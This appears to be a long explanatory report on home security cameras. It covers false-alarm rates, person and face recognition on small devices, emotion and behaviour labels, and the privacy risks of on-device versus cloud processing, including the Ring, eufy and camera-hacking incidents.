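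Size limits remove objects that look too small to be a person. Shaju, Shifa and Asghar (2025), in *Lightweight, privacy-compliant motion detection system for constrained devices*, ignore any moving area smaller than 500 pixels. They tested their system by moving a hand in front of the camera and did not count false alarms, so the benefit is unknown. A fixed limit also excludes children at shorter distances than adults. With the lens assumed earlier, a limit of 0.5% of the picture excludes adults beyond about 13 metres, and excludes a child 1.1 metres tall with the same proportions beyond about 8.5 metres. Some systems instead learn how large a person should look at each position in the picture, so they can ignore a nearby cat without also ignoring a distant adult. An insect on the lens can look as big as a person and pass either test.

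Two checks help most when they fail for different reasons, as a passive infrared sensor and a detection network do. The sensor, used as the first trigger, responds to warm moving bodies, so a coat that the network misclassifies as a person does not set it off. A cat does trigger the sensor, but the network can then reject the cat.

A system that runs its network only after an infrared sensor detects movement will also miss a person if either the sensor or the network does. In *Efficiency and Accuracy*, Diachok, Tepliakov and colleagues (2025) reported an accuracy of 76% for an infrared sensor and 90% and 98% for two cameras. In sunlight, the sensor detected movement 90% of the time at 10 a.m. but only 50% of the time at 5 p.m. If the network finds 95% of the people it is shown, the combined system would find 86% of people in the morning and 48% in the afternoon. Diachok and colleagues don't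 give the number of trials, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but a sensor that has to work in hot weather still needs to be tested in those conditions.

Adding a person detector to a plain motion trigger should reduce false alarms considerably, but there is little evidence from low-cost hardware. In *Human Recognition with YOLO to Reduce False Alarms*, Setiarso, Hirzan and Hartanto (2023) ran a motion detector on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ and recorded 20 periods of activity, compared with 14 when YOLO had to confirm a person. They count the difference as false alarms, but they had no independent record of who was there. Some of the difference may be people YOLO missed, since the two methods mainly disagreed between 20:45 and 01:00, when darkness makes people harder to detect.

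### Second models, retraining and human review

A larger model can check the few pictures the small detector selects. In the invented day above, it would check about 20 events. If it rejected 80% of the false alerts and wrongly rejected 5% of the real ones, 9 real and 2 false alerts would remain, and precision would rise from 49% to 82%. Even a model that takes a minute per event could do this on a small board, although the alert would arrive a minute late.

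Checking detections a second time has had mixed results. The second check in *Moving Like a Human* halved false detections at a threshold of 0.3 and removed two thirds at 0.5. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, a larger model on the ground checked the detections of a small YOLO model on a drone, and the change in false detections was indistinguishable from zero. Together, the two models still produced 0.64 false detections per frame, or 77 a minute at two frames a second. A larger model trained on similar pictures may well make similar mistakes.

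Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, might avoid some of these mistakes because they can take the surroundings into account. In *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026) use one to review about five seconds of video after a detector has found a weapon. They report 86% precision and 76% recall for the detector alone but give no figures for the review, so their work doesn't show whether the review helps.

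*OpenVeil* (2026), a program that obscures people in farm videos, uses a detector with labels for "cow" and "calf" as well as "person", so that animals are less likely to be labelled as people. A second network then checks whether each remaining cropped image shows a person. A front-door camera could similarly use the labels "cat", "coat" and "statue" if its detector accepts new ones.

To reduce false alarms like the one caused by the coat, the owner can mark them and the developer can retrain the detector with those pictures as examples without a person. Lohani and colleagues tested a related idea, a network that learned what one camera's view looks like without intruders and raised an alarm when the scene no longer matched. On one camera, it raised fewer false alarms than a system built on YOLO, but on the other, the YOLO system raised none outside real intrusions. Lohani and colleagues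 developed the scene-learning network, and some of them work for Foxstream, which makes surveillance software, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Retraining can also make the detector miss people. If the new pictures show the coat fifty times on its hook and never on a person, the network may learn to ignore whoever wears it, so the developer has to measure recall again after each round. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes a similar danger in cybersecurity, where people add exceptions to silence false alarms, and the exceptions accumulate and stay in place. Likewise, a zone that a camera's owner blanks out because of a coat can remain blank long after the coat is gone.

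Human review is the most flexible remedy, since a person usually needs only a glance to tell a coat from an intruder. In the systems that Lohani and colleagues describe, an operator receives a short clip from just before and after each alarm and decides whether to send a guard. This prevents most wasted trips, although the camera still raises just as many false alarms. It works only if operators have few enough clips to look at each one properly.

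### Counting false alarms per day

The most useful figure for a buyer would be the number of false alerts per camera per day, alongside the share of missed visits. Published field counts for home person detectors are hard to find, and a short test can't supply them. For example, *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes software that detects when someone covers a camera. The software raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−9.09λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 0.33. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.33 an hour, or 7.9 a day. Showing with the same confidence that a camera averages less than one false alarm a day would take three full days without any.

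The number of false alarms depends as much on filming conditions as on duration. In the same test, a method that simply compared successive frames raised 0.1 false alarms an hour on ordinary surveillance footage and 42 an hour on half an hour of footage with camera shake, bad weather and air turbulence.

The i-LIDS tests come closer to real security work. The Home Office filmed a "sterile zone" between two fences, where nobody should be, by day and night and in rain, snow and fog. Actors walked, crawled and rolled towards the fence, sometimes with a ladder. The footage also shows foxes, rabbits, bats, insects on the camera and shadows, all of which could cause false alarms. It is split into three collections of about 24 hours each. Developers could use two, and the Home Office kept the third for its own trials.

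A system had to report an intruder within ten seconds, and any later alarm counted as false. It needed an F1 score of 0.7 on the public test footage to be admitted. The Home Office required a much higher score for approval but kept the pass mark secret. According to the UK government's page *Imagery library for intelligent detection systems*, distribution of the footage ended in November 2014, but the company BRE continued to offer evaluations.

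Even this test contains far more intruders than a real site. Going by the figures Lohani and colleagues list, one camera's public test footage has 113 intrusions in about ten and a half hours. A system with 95% recall and 90% precision would report 107 of them and raise 12 false alarms, or about 27 false alarms a day. At that rate, a site with one intruder a month would find that more than 99.8% of its alarms were false.

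The counting rules also affect how many alarms are classed as false. Lohani and colleagues tested the YOLO system on this footage and found good precision and recall frame by frame. But the system kept losing intruders and finding them again, and the i-LIDS rules counted each new alarm after ten seconds as false, so its precision was poor. When the researchers ignored repeated alarms about an intruder who was still there, precision on one camera rose to 100%. On the other camera, the system repeatedly mistook an upright signboard for a person. It also failed to detect crawling intruders until they stood up.

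Manufacturers can use approval in such a test to advertise their products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Xtralis ADPRO IntrusionTrace recognized by HOSDB* includes the manufacturer's claim that its approved product "virtually eliminates false alarms", but the claim comes without a false-alarm rate per camera or a number of missed intruders. The approval doesn't prove the claim either, because manufacturers earned it on uncompressed video, whereas installed cameras usually compress theirs (Mahendrarajah, 2011, *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*).

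Vendors who claim "90% fewer false alarms" leave out the most important detail, the baseline. In the invented day, a motion detector would have raised 200 false alarms and the person detector raises 10. Its maker could truthfully advertise 95% fewer false alarms, although half of its alerts are false. A seller can also achieve such a reduction by raising the detection threshold, so the percentage means little without the recall before and after the change.

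### Burglar alarms and the police

Police forces have counted false alarms for decades, mostly from door contacts and motion sensors. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, US police responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion, and between 94% and 98% were false. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, put the share at 94% to 99% and write that each response usually takes two officers 20 minutes. By the cost rule above, responding is worthwhile only if missing a real burglary is at least 16 to 99 times as bad as a wasted trip. Police in most places give these calls low priority, and in Salt Lake City they took an average of 40 minutes to arrive.

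An alarm also counts as false when it is set off by someone who is allowed to be there. Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* reports about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, of which less than 4% involved a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a report. Most of the calls came from owners or employees tripping a sensor. A perfect person detector would have reported those people too, so better detection can't remove the largest cause of these calls. With a camera, however, somebody can look at the picture before calling the police.

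Since October 2024, Seattle police have required supporting evidence, such as video, audio, a panic alarm or a witness, before responding to calls from alarm companies, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*. A motion sensor alone is not enough. If officers arrive and the burglar alarm proves false, the alarm company pays $115.

Blackstone and colleagues collected figures from eight cities with similar policies, known as verified response. Five of them show the range:

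| City | False alarms reaching police, year before | Second year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Dallas | 57,307 | 31,358 (first year) | −45% |
| Aurora | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

Salt Lake City's policy reduced police alarm calls by an estimated 87%, close to the simple before-and-after figure. The estimate compares the city with a weighted combination of similar cities that had not adopted the policy. But both figures count only the alarms that reached the police. The sensors may have gone off just as often, with private guards or the owners dealing with the rest.

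British police stop responding to an alarm system after three false calls within twelve months, according to the national policy quoted by Devon & Cornwall Police. The policy's 2025 revision expanded the definition of a false alarm, according to NSI's *Release of 2025 NPCC Security Systems Policy* (2025), a notice from a body that approves security firms. If the camera in the invented day sent each of its ten false alerts straight to the police, it would reach the three-call limit on its first day.

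## What else can the camera infer once it has found a person?

Once a detector has drawn a box around a person, other programs can analyse the pixels inside it. Each further inference needs extra computation or stored data, though often only a little.

| Inference | Extra computation | Extra stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Counting the boxes | None |
| Path through the picture | Comparing boxes between frames | Positions of the last few boxes |
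| Same person as before | A network that describes appearance in numbers | A description of each recent passer-by |
| Who it is | A face detector and a face network | Faceprints of known people |
| Behaviour | A network that analyses several frames together | The last few seconds of video |
| Emotion | A face detector and an expression network | None, unless the system logs the labels |
| Written description or search | A model that connects pictures with words | Clips or descriptions of past events |

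Counting and tracking reuse the detector's boxes, so they cost almost nothing but inherit its mistakes.

### Clothes, build and gait

In re-identification, a network turns an image of a whole person into a list of numbers, and people who look alike get similar lists. The software compares each new list with those of people recorded earlier. The result depends largely on clothing and build, so the method works when people are seen from behind or from so far away that their faces are only a few pixels wide. It can fail if someone changes coat, and it can mistake two couriers in the same uniform for one person. Recognising people by gait, the way they walk, doesn't depend on coat colour, but it requires a sequence of frames covering at least a stride or two.

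Google has added clothing to the face recognition in its Nest home cameras, as Hall (2026) reported in June in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*. According to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, the system uses body size and clothing colour when a face isn't visible. If the camera recognises Anna's face as she leaves in a red coat, it can presumably re-identify her by the coat and attach her name when she returns with her face turned away.

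It is unclear how well this works. Schoon, a daily user, writes in *Google Home finally has a plan to fix Nest Cam ‘Familiar Faces’* that Familiar Faces "just doesn't work very well" and hopes the new signals will help. Google gives no error rate for these signals.

### How software computes and matches a faceprint

Face recognition begins with a second detector that finds the face. The software crops the face and passes it to a network that outputs a list of numbers, called a faceprint. In *Real-Time Multi-Modal Embedded Vision Framework for Object Detection Facial Emotion Recognition*, Zahid, Nishat and colleagues (2026) ran one such network, FaceNet, on a Raspberry Pi 5. FaceNet outputs 128 numbers. Its developers trained it on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, adjusting the network until photographs of the same person gave more similar lists than photographs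 of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the length of a nose. The trained network also works on people who were not in its training pictures, so an owner can add a friend with a few photographs and no retraining.

Zahid and colleagues compare two faceprints, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₂₈b₁₂₈) / (|a| × |b|)

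Here |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists are identical and gets lower as they differ more.

Suppose a faceprint had only three numbers and the owner's stored faceprint were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new picture of the owner gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the courier's face gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). For each of these lists |a| is 1, so the similarity to the stored faceprint is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the owner and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the courier. With a threshold of 0.7, the software accepts the owner and rejects the courier.

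Storage is no obstacle, because a faceprint takes up only 512 bytes at four bytes per number. Zahid and colleagues took 100 pictures of each person they enrolled, which comes to about 50 kilobytes per person if the system keeps a faceprint for every picture.

The software has to compute a courier's faceprint before it can tell that the courier is not on its list of friends. A camera set up to recognise only friends therefore still analyses the face of every stranger who comes close enough.

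### Why longer lists produce more false matches

A false match occurs when a stranger's faceprint is similar enough to a stored one to pass the threshold. Each additional person on the list gives the stranger another chance to match. Assume, for illustration, that a stranger wrongly matches any one stored person once in 1,000 comparisons, and that the comparisons are independent. With N people on the list, the chance of at least one false match is

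1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

| People on the list | Chance that a stranger matches someone | False matches a day with 20 strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13 |

The same software therefore makes a mistake every seven weeks with one person on the list and every day with 50. To give a list of 1,000 the same error rate as the list of 50, the owner would have to reduce the rate per comparison to one in 20,000. That requires a higher threshold, which makes the software miss more of the people on the list. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since a stranger who resembles one member of a family may resemble several.

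### Detection, faces and emotions on one Raspberry Pi

Zahid and colleagues built their system in Bangladesh for about $162, including a Raspberry Pi 5, a USB camera and a battery. It runs YOLOv8 Nano on every frame. On every fifth frame, if a person is present, it also looks for faces and compares them with the owner's stored faceprints. A third network assigns an emotion.

This schedule gives 5.6 frames a second, or 179 ms per frame. Running everything on every frame gives 2.1 frames a second, or 476 ms. If d is the time for detection and x the time for faces and emotions together, the two results give

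d + x = 476 and d + x/5 = 179

so x is about 371 ms and d about 105 ms. Recognising a face and labelling its expression thus takes three and a half times as long as finding the person, and it fits on the board only because it happens on one frame in five. That is often enough for a front door. Someone who is in view for 4.3 seconds appears in about 24 frames, and the system checks about five of them for faces.

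The accuracy figures come from narrow tests. For detection, Zahid and colleagues report an average precision of 0.861 out of 1. The same network scored only 31 out of 100 when Alqahtani and colleagues tested it on the COCO benchmark, so Zahid and colleagues must have used easier pictures, looser scoring, or both.

The system classified 115 pictures of known faces and 94 of unknown faces correctly, for an owner-recognition accuracy of 88%. That implies about 237 test pictures and 28 errors. If half of the errors were strangers accepted as the owner, the system accepted about 13% of strangers, or two or three of the twenty who come to the door in the example above. Zahid and colleagues don't say how many people were in the test, so the pictures may show only a few people. They also warn that accuracy falls in light below 50 lux (a dimly lit room), with masks or glasses, and when the face is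 turned away.

The system labels anyone it does not recognise as "unknown" and, according to one passage in the paper, treats them as an intruder, which would include the courier. According to the same passage, it also records strangers' emotions, but the published procedure runs the emotion network only for the owner. Changing a single condition in the program would extend it to strangers.

### What an emotion label measures

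The emotion network labels each face as angry, afraid, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. Zahid and colleagues emphasise a score of up to 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen angry face, for example, gets a higher "angry" score than a randomly chosen other face 97% of the time. Choosing the right label out of six is harder, and the system's accuracy settled at 70–75%. Its average precision was 0.90 for anger but only 0.63 for fear. Zahid and colleagues point out that fear and surprise both involve raised brows, wide eyes and an open mouth, so they often can't be told apart in a still picture.

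Even a perfect score would show only that the network's answers match the labels people gave the pictures. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others argue that a facial expression is poor evidence of what someone feels. People scowl when they concentrate or look into the sun, and they are often angry without scowling. The meaning of an expression also varies with situation and culture.

Defenders of emotion recognition build on the work of Paul Ekman, who argued that a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions in all cultures. Researchers such as Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen reply to critics that, across many cultures, expressions and emotions occur together more often than chance would explain. They also argue for using many more than six categories and for including voice, posture and context.

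This defence supports a statistical link, which is too weak to show that a particular courier is angry. A system that picks one of six labels from a still picture also leaves out most of the other information the defenders consider important. Its output is best read as a description of the face, such as "frowning", not of the person's state of mind.

### Behaviour labels and rare events

A program can assign some behaviour labels without running another neural network. For example, it can report "loitering" whenever it tracks someone for more than a minute, although this rule also flags a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door.

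Labels such as "fighting" depend on movement, so the software has to analyse several frames together. One method extends the convolution filter across successive frames. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three frames has 27 numbers instead of 9, so it needs three times as many multiplications at each position.

Dutta, Boral and Suseela (2025), in *Intelligent Image Sensing for Crime Analysis*, trained a violence detector for video from a Raspberry Pi camera. They used at most 500 clips of five to ten seconds, some from collections of hockey fights. They report 83% accuracy, 91% precision and 74% recall. Their reported F1 score of 90% must be a mistake, because that precision and recall give 82%. Processing took about two seconds per frame, so the system could analyze only about five frames during a ten-second fight.

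The precision figure would not hold at a front door. Together, the three figures imply that about half the test examples were violent and that the system wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the others. If one clip in 1,000 from a real camera shows violence, then

precision = 0.001 × 0.74 / (0.001 × 0.74 + 0.999 × 0.076) = 1%

About 99 of 100 violence alerts would be false, and each would wrongly suggest that the people filmed had been fighting.

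### Descriptions and searches in plain language

A vision-language model lets owners go beyond a fixed list of labels. In May 2026, Google began letting owners describe in their own words the event that should trigger an action, such as "Person takes out the trash" (Google, 2026). If face recognition is on, the description can include a name, as in "Luke gets out of car".

Owners can also search past footage. If they have told the system that their nanny is called Alice, they can ask when the nanny came home, and the software may search for the face tagged Alice. A camera installed to report visitors can then produce a record of an employee's working hours without anyone watching the video. The written summaries also include details that a detector never outputs, such as "someone in a white T-shirt" in a sample on Google's store page.

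These models need far more memory than detection does. The Graz prototype's language model also needed far more, even though it only worded short alerts. Apple's iOS 27 software summarizes motion alerts and leaves the camera unchanged, but MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App* reports that the new features need an Apple TV or HomePod speaker with this year's software. They also require an iCloud+ plan with at least two terabytes of storage, according to MacRumors' *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (2026).

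### Recognition features from Ring, Google and Apple

Amazon's camera company Ring started offering face recognition in the United States on 9 December 2025. According to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), the feature is off until the owner turns it on. Owners can name up to 50 people and then receive alerts such as "Mom at Front Door". Ring told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, that the recognition runs in the cloud. This is probably why it doesn't work with Ring's end-to-end encryption, which is meant to keep the company's servers from reading the video.

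According to Ring's help page *Familiar Faces*, the system adds a stranger's face to the owner's library as a "New Face" when it is clearly visible, and deletes it if it does not recognise the person again within 30 days. A courier who comes every week can therefore stay in the library indefinitely without being named. If the owner deletes the entry, the courier's next visit creates a new one. Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) or Quebec because of local laws, and people who never bought such cameras are suing Amazon and Google, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026).

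Google stores face data in different places depending on the camera. Newer Nest models keep it in their internal memory, along with the descriptions of clothing and build. Older models that were set up in the Nest app keep it in the cloud, as do the onn cameras that Walmart sells for Google's system. All the Nest cameras in a home share one face library, so a new camera can recognise people the household named years earlier.

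Apple's system uses a home hub, such as a HomePod or an Apple TV. Logitech (2020), which makes a compatible doorbell, states that the hub processes the video before uploading it in encrypted form. According to Apple's *Use Face Recognition in Home on iPhone*, the system compares visitors with recent visitors and with people tagged in the owner's photo library, so it can recognise someone from a holiday photograph.

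In October 2026 Apple announced a range of home accessories developed with LG and Schneider Electric. The range includes four LG cameras that recognise people, familiar faces, pets, vehicles and packages when used with a hub, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils Apple Home Collection, a new lineup of smart home accessories* (2026). MacRumors (2026) reported that orders for some of the accessories would open on 13 November, with availability from December. Apple reportedly plans a camera of its own for 2027.

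### How an update turns a detector into a recogniser

A person detector and a face recogniser can use the same lens, sensor and processor. If the recognition runs in the cloud, the company can add it by changing only the program on its servers. A camera bought to detect people may therefore later be able to identify them by name. Ring's Familiar Faces feature required a 2K or 4K camera at launch, but Ring's help page now also lists thirteen 1080p models, including the older Video Doorbell 2. Google announced on its community site that it had similarly extended written descriptions to earlier Nest cameras.

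The owner has to switch Ring's feature on, but the main switch covers "all current and future eligible devices", except any the owner turns off individually. Visitors can't tell from the outside whether the feature is on.

Adding face recognition to a single-board computer doesn't require the cloud. Zahid and colleagues mention EdgeFace, a face recognition network with 1.77 million parameters, while the smallest YOLO26 detector has 2.5 million. A board that can run the detector therefore probably has room for a face recognition network too, and the owner can install one as ordinary software.

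Resolution sets a firmer limit. With the lens assumed earlier, the picture covers 1.2 metres in width for every metre of distance. A face 15 centimetres wide then takes up

picture width in pixels / (8 × distance in metres)

At two metres, a face spans 120 pixels of a 1080p picture's 1,920-pixel width, but only six pixels in a picture 96 pixels wide, which is far too few to recognise anyone. Doorbells usually have wider lenses, which make faces smaller. Ring gives a recognition range of about two metres for its 1080p cameras and three to four metres for sharper ones. The range shrinks if the owner mounts the camera higher than the recommended 1.2 metres.

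Shrinking the picture for the detector, as the Graz prototype does, doesn't prevent face recognition, because new software can crop the face from the original frame. The sensor itself has to be low-resolution to rule it out. Too little memory for a face network is also a barrier, unless the device can send its pictures to a larger computer. A device that can't receive new software can't gain face recognition later, but it can't receive security fixes either.

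*Apple's Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test* (Barr, 2026) describes a rumoured Apple sensor that would interpret scenes at very low resolution without recording video. If the resolution is low enough, no update could recover a face from its images, but the sensor might still tell members of a household apart by their height and the colour of their clothes.

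## Does processing on the device protect the people being filmed?

Processing video on the device protects people fairly well from the company that made the camera but hardly at all from the camera's owner, who may well be the bigger concern for a neighbour or a nanny.

### Who might misuse the footage

| Possible misuser | Example | Effect of local processing |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Uses customers' video to train its software | Large, if no pictures leave the building |
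| Maker's staff | Browse customers' recordings | Large, if no pictures leave the building |
| Intruder | Watches live video or steals clips | Mixed: no central store to rob, but the camera remains a target |
| Police | Obtain video from the maker without asking the owner | Moderate: they have to approach the owner or seize the device |
| Owner | Watches a neighbour, visitor or employee | Almost none |
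| Others in the household | Track a partner's or teenager's movements | Almost none |

Protection against the maker and its staff depends on every picture staying in the building, including those in alerts and backups.

When video is stored on a company's servers, the police can ask the company for it. In the United States, companies can in many cases decide whether to hand over customers' data, according to a lawyer interviewed for Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026). If the only copy is on a memory card in the owner's home, the owner at least learns of the request. But the owner may agree to it, and a neighbour who was filmed has no say either way.

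The owner chooses the settings, reads every alert and can often install different software. Keeping the video at home therefore does not protect a nanny from her employer. Within a household, the person who set up the camera usually controls the account and can check when their partner came home. The person who set it up may also keep access after moving out if nobody changes the password.

### From a full frame to one sentence

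The prototype from FH Joanneum, the university of applied sciences in Graz, is about as strict as software alone can make a camera. It handles a visit in four steps:

1. The detector finds people and objects in a frame. The program then releases the memory that held the picture, without writing it to disk or sending it anywhere.
2. A second part of the program checks the results for the five types of event described earlier, such as a person arriving or an object disappearing.
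3. The program sends a short text message to a language model on the same board. The message contains the time, the type of event, a label such as "person" and a brief description, but no picture and no box positions.
4. The language model writes one or two sentences. Only this text may leave the device, and the program also adds it to a log.

Processing video on the device without saving it leaves no past footage for staff to browse, thieves to steal or police to demand. But someone who takes control of the device can still watch through the camera from then on.

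Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues argue that their design cannot transmit picture data because no such data exists by the time the program sends anything. That holds only while the program stays as they wrote it. Every frame passes through the memory of a general-purpose computer, and a few extra lines of code would save the frames. Their demonstration displays live video with a box drawn around a teddy bear, so anyone at that screen could watch the room.

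### Does the prototype comply with European law?

The paper's title describes the monitoring as "GDPR-compliant" (the General Data Protection Regulation is the European Union's main privacy law). The abstract's only compliance claim is that the system aligns with Article 5(1)(c), which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The prototype does well on that requirement, but the GDPR has many others.

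The regulation still applies when a camera deletes a picture within a fraction of a second, because it defines processing as any operation on personal data, including collection and erasure. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues themselves write that the personal data is "processed and discarded". An organisation that runs such a camera therefore needs a legal basis for filming and must inform the people it films.

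The text log can be personal data too. Suppose the camera covers the hall of someone who lives alone. On weekdays, the log records a person at about 07:40 and again at about 18:10. On Friday evening, it records that a suitcase is no longer in view, and the next entry is on Sunday night. The log contains no name, but anyone who knows the address can work out whose routine this is and when the flat is empty. In a busy station, the same log would reveal little about any individual.

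Other records can make the log more revealing. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues suggest that a later version could use floor plans and staff rosters to write more useful alerts. Even without face recognition, an employer with a roster could often tell which employee arrived late. They also warn that the language model occasionally adds plausible details that are not in the data, so the log could contain false statements about an identifiable person.

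An outside observer can't confirm that the device deletes its frames. The team describes the system as open source, so an expert can inspect the published program, but a visitor can't check that the camera over the door runs it. Measuring network traffic helps a little, because regular picture uploads should stand out. A typical alert is about fifty characters long, while even a small compressed picture takes up several thousand bytes. But measuring traffic wouldn't reveal frames saved to a memory card.

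The prototype is a good example of data minimisation, but the claim of compliance goes too far, because compliance also depends on who installs the camera, where and for what purpose.

### Eufy's "local" cameras

Eufy, a camera brand of the electronics company Anker, advertised local storage with the slogan "No Clouds or Costs". In November 2022 the security consultant Paul Moore publicly asked why his eufy doorbell was sending pictures of faces to the company's servers (Showers, 2022, *Eufy responds to allegations of insecure cameras, violation of privacy laws*).

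According to MacRumors' *Anker's Eufy Cameras Caught Uploading Content to the Cloud Without User Consent* (2022), the cameras uploaded thumbnails, small stills from the video, even when the owner had not activated cloud storage. They did not appear to upload full video automatically. The app used the thumbnails for phone notifications and for starting a live view away from home.

Moore could still open images on the server after deleting the local data, according to Tom's Guide's *Eufy cameras allegedly uploaded data to the cloud*. When he repeated the test with a different camera, base station and username, eufy's system still linked his picture to the same face-recognition ID.

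Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review* reports that journalists at The Verge also found unencrypted live streams soon after Moore's discovery. Anker later admitted that its cameras had not always used the end-to-end encryption it had promised, according to Digital Trends' *Anker finally admits to Eufy security camera issues*.

*Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces the terms of a settlement between New York's attorney general and three eufy distributors. Investigators found that anyone with the web address of an active stream could watch it without logging in, and that an outsider might have been able to work out the address. The distributors missed these flaws because they lacked an adequate process for testing security. They agreed to pay $450,000 and to show regularly that eufy's developer encrypts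 video and tests its products.

Running the detector at home would not have prevented any of this. Notifications with pictures and live views on a phone still send images out of the house. A buyer who wants a local camera should therefore ask what its notifications contain and whether the maker can read them. The Graz design avoids the problem by sending only text.

### Staff access at Ring

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Ring in May 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring stored customers' videos unencrypted, and before the summer of 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch and download every customer's videos.

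The FTC alleges that between June and August 2017 one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring's systems did not detect this, and when a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. In 2018 another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings, and a third gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's videos. The FTC adds that Ring cannot know how often such things happened, because it had no adequate monitoring until February 2019.

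If the recordings had stayed in customers' homes, staff would have had no central collection to browse. But some of them had a business reason to watch the videos, as they were labelling people and objects to help train Ring's software. Detectors need such examples, so a camera that does all its processing locally may still depend on video from other people's homes. The settlement required Ring's owner, Amazon, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023), a notice from a US privacy group. The company also agreed to pay $5.8 million.

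### Break-ins and stolen cameras

In the known cases, most intruders got in with weak or reused passwords. The FTC alleges that attackers broke into the accounts of about 55,000 US Ring customers between January 2019 and March 2020, using passwords they had guessed or stolen from other websites. In at least 910 accounts they took further actions, such as watching video. Some used the cameras' speakers to threaten children and elderly people.

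Ring had made it easy for attackers to guess passwords. According to one of its internal documents, the company allowed thousands of login attempts a second from a single internet address, when half a dozen a day would have been appropriate. Trying a list of 1,000 common passwords takes one second at 1,000 attempts a second, but 167 days at six a day. Ring introduced two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as the password, in May 2019, but fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year.

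In 2025, South Korean police arrested four people suspected of hacking 120,000 cameras in homes, hospitals, saunas and other places. According to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025), the suspects worked separately and exploited passwords with repeated characters or sequences of numbers. One of them broke into about 63,000 cameras and made 545 illegal videos, which sold for about 35 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold*. South Korea's science ministry then considered a rule that would keep home cameras from working until the owner set a complex username and password.

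More technical detail is known about a campaign in June and July 2026 against 14,530 cameras made by Dahua, a Chinese manufacturer. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) describes how the security firm Hunt.io found the attacker's logs on an unprotected server. The attacker got into 12,324 of the cameras (85%) by guessing passwords, starting with "admin" as both username and password. A flaw that bypassed the login gave access to another 1,923, and the remaining 283 were reachable through a relay service that connects to a camera by its serial number.

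Most of these cameras were in Ukraine and Russia. In October, Ukraine's cyber-security response team reported further break-ins in which attackers combined predictable serial numbers with weak passwords or software flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (2026). Security flaws were also an issue in a settlement under which two companies agreed to stop selling Dahua and Hikvision cameras in Nebraska, according to *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* from the Nebraska Attorney General's Office.

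Armies use hacked cameras too. Hackers followed the movements of Israeli security forces near the Lebanese border through a camera on a poultry farm, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Korean outlet iNews24 (Jeong, 2026). Ukraine has secured or disconnected about 40,000 risky cameras since 2022.

Running the detector on the camera doesn't stop an intruder who logs in to the camera. If the owner can watch live video over the internet, so can anyone with the password. A device that sends only text and accepts no outside connections is much harder to break into. If the device also discards its frames, an intruder can see only what it films after the break-in.

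A thief can also take the whole camera. In September 2026, hackers pulled down a roadside camera made by Flock Safety, which sells number-plate readers to police, and copied nearly all its data, according to *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026). They recovered 27,321 clips of one or two seconds each, according to *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (TechSpot, 2026). The clips were encrypted, but the key was in an unencrypted part of the same device. Much of the camera's most sensitive storage stayed locked.

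Flock had said that physical access to a camera would not expose footage, because pictures stayed on it only briefly after upload. The clips appear to contradict that. A doorbell that stores video outdoors carries the same risk, and encrypting its memory helps only if a thief can't also get the key.

### Technical protections and what they cost

| Protection | What it removes | Cost in detection accuracy |
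|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | Faces and fine detail, except close to the camera | More missed people, especially far away |
| Thermal sensor | Colours, print and much facial detail | People stand out less in hot surroundings |
| Depth sensor | Colours, print and much facial detail | Cheap models have a short range |
| Face blurring | The faces that the software finds | None if blurring follows detection |
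| Masking of neighbouring property | Everything in the masked area | Misses people there and some at its edge |
| End-to-end encryption | Access by the maker and its staff | Rules out a larger detector on the maker's server |
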